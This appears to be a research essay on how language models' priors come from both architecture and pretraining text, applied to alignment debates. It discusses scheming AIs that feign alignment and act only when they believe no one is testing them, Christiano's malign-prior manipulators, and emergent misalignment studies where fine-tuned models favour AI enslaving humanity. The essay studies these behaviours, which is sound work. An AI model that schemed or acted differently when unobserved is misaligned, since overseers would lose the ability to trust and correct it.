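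The comparison is also a poor test of whether a model prefers short programs. A mixture of the 177,591 programs without the KT code could have exactly the right weights and still fall infinitely far behind the KT code on random digits. Every program would soon make a wrong prediction, so the mixture would give the sequence a probability of zero. A predictor stays close to the KT code by allowing for sequences without a pattern.

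This may also explain the result for a small neural network trained only on outputs of the 177,591 programs. Its loss was 112.4 bits higher than the KT code's, and the gap was still growing by 5.1 bits per digit. The network would not have learned from its training data to allow for random sequences.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions could come from any weighted mixture of the listed programs. They rejected this in 80 of 91 cases, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. But, as they point out, any model that gives some probability to sequences outside the list must fail this test. Both a model of human text and a universal inductor would fail it.

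### How the digits are written

Before calculating the losses, Zenil and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 so that they added up to 1, much as Wyeth had done. One model had assigned up to 83% of its probability to other tokens, and the rescaling discarded this. If the three digits together have a probability of 17%, rescaling reduces the loss by about 2.6 bits per digit, or 61 bits over 24 digits.

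The probability that a base model gives to tokens other than 0, 1 and 2 is part of its prior, since text made up entirely of those digits is uncommon. Comparing the model with predictors that handle only three symbols requires discarding that probability and rescaling the rest, but this removes some of the influence of text that the test might otherwise detect. The three models whose excess levelled off had given the most probability to other tokens, so the researchers don't treat the levelling off as an unambiguous result.

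They also measured how far each model's loss depended on a program's length, on a scale where the mixture of programs scores 0 and the KT code scores 1. As model size increased, the score fell in one model family and rose in another. But when they put a space after each digit, most of the decline in the first family disappeared, and the score of a 12-billion-parameter model in the second fell from 2.47 to −1.74. They conclude that the results do not establish an effect of model size in either direction.

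A universal inductor should hardly be affected by the spaces. A program that generates the digits needs only a short addition to put a space after each one, so the spaces would add at most a small, fixed number of bits to the total loss. A model of human text is more likely to treat the two versions differently, because "0120" and "0 1 2 0" occur in different kinds of documents. The change in scores is some evidence for describing language models as models of human text, although it could also mean that the scale is unreliable.

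Training models to follow instructions or to reason barely changed the scores in the two families where the researchers could compare them with the base model. The researchers also estimated the prior over programs that each model's predictions implied. These estimates were no more alike within a family than between families, with average correlations of about 0.2 in both cases. Repeated measurements of the same model varied because the software that ran it did not always return the same probabilities, so differences smaller than this variation cannot be interpreted.

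### The pull of common text

Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, show that common text can make a model depart from a simple rule. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reported that GPT-4 sometimes produced a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do", instead of the encoded message. A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when they were highly probable as English but only 47% when they were least probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones. The cipher's rule is the same in both cases, so an exact decoder would do equally well on both. But a Bayesian decoder that sometimes misread letters would make similar mistakes. Suppose the message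 is "way of thanking", and the letters as read fit that phrase 10 times better than "way of thinking". If "way of thinking" is 1,000 times as common, the decoder will still rate it 100 times as probable.

A cipher can also reveal what a model favours when it has no evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, so an unbiased model would give each shift a probability of about 3.8%.

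Cheng and colleagues assumed that a model's preferences in each case were the sum of a fixed prior, the evidence in the prompt and some noise. When the prompts contain no evidence, the average of the model's preferences over many prompts is close to the prior. All three models had clearly uneven priors over the shifts, and the priors differed between models. The paper treats these priors as summaries of behaviour, not as something stored in the network.

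These preferences are part of the base model's prior in the broad sense, but the experiment doesn't establish where they came from. They may reflect how often each shift appears in text, where a shift of 13 is especially common. A model might also favour certain numbers as answers whatever the question, or have picked up a preference in later training.

### Patterns that web text already contains

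All these tests have the same limitation, because text from the web includes program code, tables of measurements, lists of numbers and explanations of binary arithmetic as well as prose. Delétang and colleagues considered it possible, though unlikely, that some websites in Chinchilla's training data contained images or audio encoded as text. Even without encoded images, the training data would have included many sequences in which each number is close to the one before.

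A text-trained model can achieve a low loss on a sequence of digits for several reasons. It may have learned the pattern from similar sequences in its corpus. It may have learned a more general skill, such as finding a repeated block and continuing it, from many kinds of text. Or its architecture may make such patterns easy to learn from almost any data.

In earlier experiments, untrained GPT-2 networks had only a slight preference for repetitive sequences, so pretrained ones must develop most of their ability during training. But the training doesn't have to be on text. Bloem's transformer, trained only on random computation, predicted Wikipedia better than a Markov model could. Because very different training distributions can produce skill at finding patterns within a prompt, observing that skill in a text-trained model isn't enough to determine how much the text contributed.

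Poor results are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 may do badly on music because it lacks a suitable prior, because its tokenizer splits the characters awkwardly, or because 1,024 samples are too few to learn from. Zenil and colleagues got different results when they added spaces, which shows how much can depend on such details.

A more informative experiment would train the same architecture on two versions of a corpus, one with code, tables and strings of digits removed, and test how well each model predicts program outputs. A large difference would mean that this ability depends on the removed material, but a small one would not rule out the influence of text, because ordinary prose also contains lists, refrains and quotations within quotations. Test sequences generated from newly invented rules would be unlikely to appear in the training data, but the models could still have learned from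 text how to detect rules of that kind.

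## Arguments about AI alignment that mix up the priors

The difficulty of separating the text's influence from the learner's also affects AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of the concern is about situations that never occur in training, where the data don't determine how a system will behave. Several well-known arguments about these situations depend on a "prior", and the people debating them have sometimes meant different priors.

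### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI assistant might therefore predict that it will do the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI.

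The researchers trained each version on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality material. One version used ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the web text. The remaining two used ordinary data plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and showed the systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

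The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two actions to choose between. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

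| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% could come from models with no strong tendency either way. The evidence that text about bad AI makes models worse is therefore fairly weak, especially since adding more such documents had no effect on the textbook questions. Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the synthetic documents did not cover.

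All four models then received the same further training on conversations and on people's preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra text about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later.

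Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The models trained on them scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and acknowledge that a choice between two written options is a simplistic measure of how an AI would act.

They use "alignment prior" to mean the mixture of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona, or character. This is part of what we have called the base model's prior. The architecture was the same in all four cases, so differences this large very probably come from the training distribution.

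### The argument in the comments

RogerDearnaley's 2026 forum post *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* recommends alignment pretraining and reviews earlier work on it. In the comments, Gurkenglas objected that the initial prior contains both an aligned AI and one that pretends to be aligned, and that no choice of training data can change the ratio between them. RogerDearnaley answered that a base model's prior contains a vast range of personas, most of them human, in proportions that tend to match the training corpus. More text about aligned AI would then make an aligned persona more likely to emerge when developers start turning the base model into an assistant.

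Gurkenglas restated the objection by treating each stage of training as Bayesian updating. A randomly initialized network encodes a distribution over hypotheses, and pretraining updates that distribution into the base model's, which serves as the prior for the next stage. If one hypothesis starts out three times as probable as another and both predict all the pretraining data equally well, it is still three times as probable afterward, just as the odds between rules A and B stayed the same after 010101.

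The hypotheses in this argument are about what the network itself might be. It might be a very capable agent with good aims that predicts text, or one with bad aims that predicts text equally well so that people will use it. The two could respond differently to some inputs, such as Gurkenglas's example of a convincing argument against the training method. Developers who had such an argument would not use the method, so they would never train a system on the argument. Pretraining would therefore not influence the aims that the system pursued after reading it.

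RogerDearnaley apologized for the misunderstanding but still took the objection to be about characters in the text, such as an AI that behaves well in a story but might secretly be waiting for a chance to betray people. RogerDearnaley proposed writing stories and factual documents in which AI systems have been in use for many years and have never betrayed people, despite plenty of opportunities.

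This works against characters that betray people at random. A character that does so on 1% of occasions has a probability of about 0.00004 of staying loyal on 1,000 occasions, so text that shows loyalty on all 1,000 reduces its odds relative to a loyal character by a factor of about 23,000. Gurkenglas accepted this but worried about a schemer that acts only when it is convinced that nobody is testing it. Such a character would behave loyally in nearly all the same stories, so the stories would hardly change its odds.

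Even if the stories ruled out every such character, that would not address Gurkenglas's original point. An agent with hidden aims can predict a story about a loyal AI as accurately as one without them, because the story describes the character's behavior, not the predictor's.

A third participant then put the objection in terms of a randomly initialized transformer. RogerDearnaley replied that the study had nothing to do with such a network, and the participant explained that the comment was a response to Gurkenglas. RogerDearnaley then acknowledged misunderstanding Gurkenglas, explaining that thinking of a randomly initialized model as "a bag of priors" was unfamiliar.

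Gurkenglas was discussing the learner's prior and RogerDearnaley was discussing the base model's prior, so their main claims are compatible. The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports RogerDearnaley's claim that text can change the balance between personas. It doesn't test Gurkenglas's claim, because a well-aligned model and a model only pretending to be aligned would both choose the good action.

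Gurkenglas's conclusion follows if training is Bayesian, a condition Gurkenglas states openly. But gradient descent is not an exact Bayesian sampler, so the data could affect which of two equally good solutions it reaches, even though both fit the data. The third participant made the related point that what matters in practice is which systems we build, and that different data can change this a great deal.

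RogerDearnaley's last comment in the exchange goes too far the other way by suggesting that a random network's simplicity bias approximates the Solomonoff prior. The simplicity bias that researchers have measured differs from the Solomonoff prior, and it does not establish whether a random network gives meaningful weight to honest or deceptive agents, or how much it gives to each.

Researchers could test how much the learner matters by training different architectures on the same corpora, each from several sets of initial weights, and comparing their behaviour in situations the corpora leave out. Differences between architectures would support Gurkenglas's concern. But behavioural tests could not detect a schemer that recognizes them as tests, so researchers would also need a way to examine what the networks compute internally.

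### Agents inside the Solomonoff prior

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs could manipulate anyone who relies on its predictions. Such a program would be another hypothesis that fits the data until a prediction matters. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in more detail.

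*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where this could matter. People want to know what someone would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so they use a universal inductor to predict the bits this person will eventually produce, and they act on the prediction.

Some of the inductor's programs simulate an entire universe, and they are short because they only need to specify simple laws of physics. The Solomonoff prior doesn't limit running time, so advanced civilizations could develop in some of these universes. Their inhabitants might realize that people elsewhere use universal inductors to make decisions. They could then write a copy of the data those people would give an inductor into a simple, easily located part of their own universe, followed by a continuation chosen to influence the decision. The program that reads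 out this part of their universe is one of the inductor's hypotheses.

This only works if the program has enough weight. Suppose the honest hypothesis needs 400 bits for our laws of physics and 300 bits to say where in our universe the data come from. The manipulators' program might need 400 bits for its own physics, 50 to find their message, and 200 to pick out this sequence from all those they imitate. It would then be 50 bits shorter and have about $10^{15}$ times the weight, and those odds would hold until the two programs made different predictions. These numbers are invented, and adding 100 bits to the manipulators' program would reverse the result. Christiano expects the manipulators to have an advantage because they can concentrate on sequences that important decisions depend on, while the honest hypothesis has to specify where its data are among everything in our universe.

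The dominance bound limits the damage, since the inductor can lose at most 700 bits more than the honest hypothesis. If the manipulators make confident false predictions, their program quickly loses its weight. But the bound does not restrict when the errors occur, and a single error about the person in the sealed room could do great harm.

Cole Wyeth used to think that this was not really an attack, because if a proper method of reasoning takes seriously that it may be in a simulation, then perhaps we should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he has partly changed his mind. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist questioned how agents inside a program could understand an inductor well enough to control it, when using the inductor takes so much more computing power than the program does.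 A commenter replied that such a gap is common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, but conceded that a malign hypothesis has to use a more efficient algorithm than the inductor that contains it.

This is a severe restriction for a neural network. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't simulate a universe for billions of years to find out what its inhabitants would do. It would need a shortcut that produced the same predictions, and gradient descent would have to find that shortcut through small improvements. GPT-2's trouble with fixed shuffles of English also suggests that transformers are far from universal induction. Applying the malign-prior argument to language models would therefore require much more evidence about what they can compute and what training can find.

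The argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign cannot be dismissed by saying that language models learned from people and so have a human prior. That reply concerns the training distribution, and a malign hypothesis by design predicts the training data as well as its honest competitors do. A universal inductor that had read every human text would be just as exposed to the problem. If anything protects a neural network, it is the difference between its learner's prior and Solomonoff's.

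Pretraining text can create a similar danger in a base model. If someone prompts the model for a research paper from a distant future in which scientists have solved alignment, the model has to predict what kind of author would write it. It might give some probability to a deceptive AI that has taken over by then. Unlike Christiano's argument, this one depends on the base model's prior, so different pretraining text could change the result. Researchers could test this by varying the pretraining text about AI, as Tice and colleagues did, and sampling many such papers from each model.

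### Counting goals

An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) estimates a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce schemers if used to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. He bases a fairly large part of his case for expecting schemers on a counting argument.

An AI might get high reward in training because it cares about what the training rewards, but only a fairly narrow range of goals fits this description. Power is useful for almost any ambitious long-term goal, so an AI with such a goal could also scheme, meaning that it gets high reward as a way of gaining power. There seem to be many more goals of this second kind. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of this argument, which gives all the goals equal probability, from a "hazy" version, which concludes only that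 scheming deserves substantial weight because it can arise in so many ways. He relies on the hazy version.

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains that a deceptive model tries to look aligned, so during training it behaves just like an aligned one. Whether training produces an aligned or a deceptive model therefore has to depend on the inductive bias.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize, because vastly more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than get both right. Yet networks do generalize, as the seven-bit experiments showed for simple targets. They conclude that it makes no sense to give every function, or every goal, the same probability. They also question whether a network has anything like a separate slot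 that training could fill with a goal.

The odds of scheming depend heavily on the measure used to weight goals. Suppose one goal that the developers intend and about a million ($2^{20}$) goals that lead to scheming all fit the training data. If every goal is equally probable, the odds are about a million to one in favour of scheming. Weighting each goal by the length of its description, as the Solomonoff prior weights programs, can reverse these odds. If the intended goal takes 50 bits and each scheming goal takes 80, the scheming goals have a combined weight of $2^{20} \times 2^{-80}$, or $2^{-60}$. The intended goal has a weight of $2^{-50}$, which makes it 1,024 times as probable. But if the scheming goals take only 60 bits each, scheming is 1,024 times as probable as the intended goal.

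Replacing the uniform measure with a preference for simplicity does not refute the counting argument, because the answer then depends on the choice of reference machine and on description lengths that nobody has measured. Hubinger argued that simplicity might favour a schemer, because it can have any simple goal and work out that it should behave well in training. An aligned model needs the particular goal that people intended, which may be complicated. A preference for fast computation would count against the schemer, since the extra reasoning takes time. Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because he thinks the difference in length is small.

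Another answer to Belrose and Pope is that researchers spent decades finding architectures and training methods that generalize. The fact that networks generalize now doesn't mean it was wrong to expect trouble beforehand, and nobody has yet done a similar search for methods that avoid scheming. Measurements of random networks give this answer some support, since not every design strongly preferred simple functions.

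In *counting arguments in ai safety*, Samuel Ratnam describes the general form of a counting argument. If there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Knowledge of the learner's prior or the base model's prior could be such a reason. For a language model, the base model's prior is usually more relevant, because the training that might produce a schemer starts from a base model, not from random weights.

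The evidence from generalization concerns the learner's prior. It shows that a uniform count poorly predicts what training finds, but not whether the correct measure favours schemers. The base model's prior might favour ordinary human motives, which are common in text, and Tice and colleagues showed that text can shift some of the relevant preferences. But human text also describes plenty of people who behave well for selfish reasons.

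A more direct test would be to give systems training that fits several goals and see which ones they adopt. Langosco and colleagues did this with a video game that rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The experiment confirms that an agent can learn an unintended goal even when the intended one fits the training equally well, but it used a small network trained from random weights, and neither goal required deception. To estimate the chance of scheming in a language model, researchers would have to repeat such an experiment many times from the same base model, with goals that differ in whether they make scheming worthwhile, and count the outcomes.

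### Why narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment comes closer to this, because researchers start from a trained language model and find that it prefers one of two solutions that fit the new data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including answers in favour of AI enslaving humanity. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

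The training data would fit a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged. The fine-tuned network is a learner too, so it can loosely be said to have an inductive bias towards the broader rule, but that bias comes partly from the text it was pretrained on. Its behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that neural networks in general favour the broader rule.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in three model families and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. But all of these models were transformers pretrained on broadly similar text, so we can't tell from these results whether the architecture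 or the text was responsible.

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked why models learn general misalignment rather than the narrow kind. They first had to produce a narrowly misaligned model, one that gives bad medical advice but behaves well otherwise. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not work, but penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects, measured by KL divergence, did.

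The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one for the same size of change to the model, and random disturbances damaged it less. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution. The model could therefore learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning favoured the general one.

A short calculation suggests why efficiency matters. Let $v$ be a change of length 1 to the model's weights, and let $s$ be the rate at which the loss falls as the weights move in that direction. A step of gradient descent with size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\delta = -\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, so the distance it covers along $v$ is

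$$\delta^{\top}v = -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\top}v = \eta\,s$$

If the general direction lowers the loss three times as fast as the narrow one, the first step moves the weights three times as far in the general direction as in the narrow one. The optimizer moves the weights further in directions that lower the loss faster, whatever data the network was trained on. But the weights at the start of fine-tuning determine which directions those are, and those weights depend on the pretraining text.

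Some evidence suggests that pretraining text made the general direction efficient. Soligo and colleagues found that moving along this direction changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than moving along the narrow one, as one would expect if the model already used something like it to predict human writing. RogerDearnaley notes that OpenAI researchers traced emergent misalignment to pretraining documents about people such as war criminals and misogynists. Someone who gives harmful advice on one subject in a text often behaves badly in other ways too, so representing these traits together should help a model predict text. The control with the security class fits this explanation, because the code was the same but no longer suggested a malicious author.

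*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a related study in which training on aesthetic preferences had the same effect. Preferences in art or music are not harmful in themselves, so their link to bad behaviour presumably comes from associations the model had already learned.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether extra text about well-behaved AI protects a model against emergent misalignment, and it didn't. The explanation from text could still be right. RogerDearnaley suggests that the persona involved may be a human criminal, in which case changing only the text about AI would have little effect. The measurements may also be too noisy.

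*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about the phenomenon itself. The study reproduced the broad misalignment and at first found that a few good examples were enough to remove it, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and aligned again. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment. If a property as superficial as response length can change the result this much, an explanation based on deep features of human text may be too ambitious for some of the reported effects.

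Nobody seems to have varied the learner and the pretraining text separately in these experiments. One could pretrain two architectures on each of two corpora, one ordinary and one without text about malicious people, and then fine-tune all four models on the same bad medical advice. If the filtered corpus made both architectures learn only to give bad medical advice, the pretraining text would explain most of the effect. If one architecture generalized broadly after either corpus and the other did so after neither, the learner would explain most of it.
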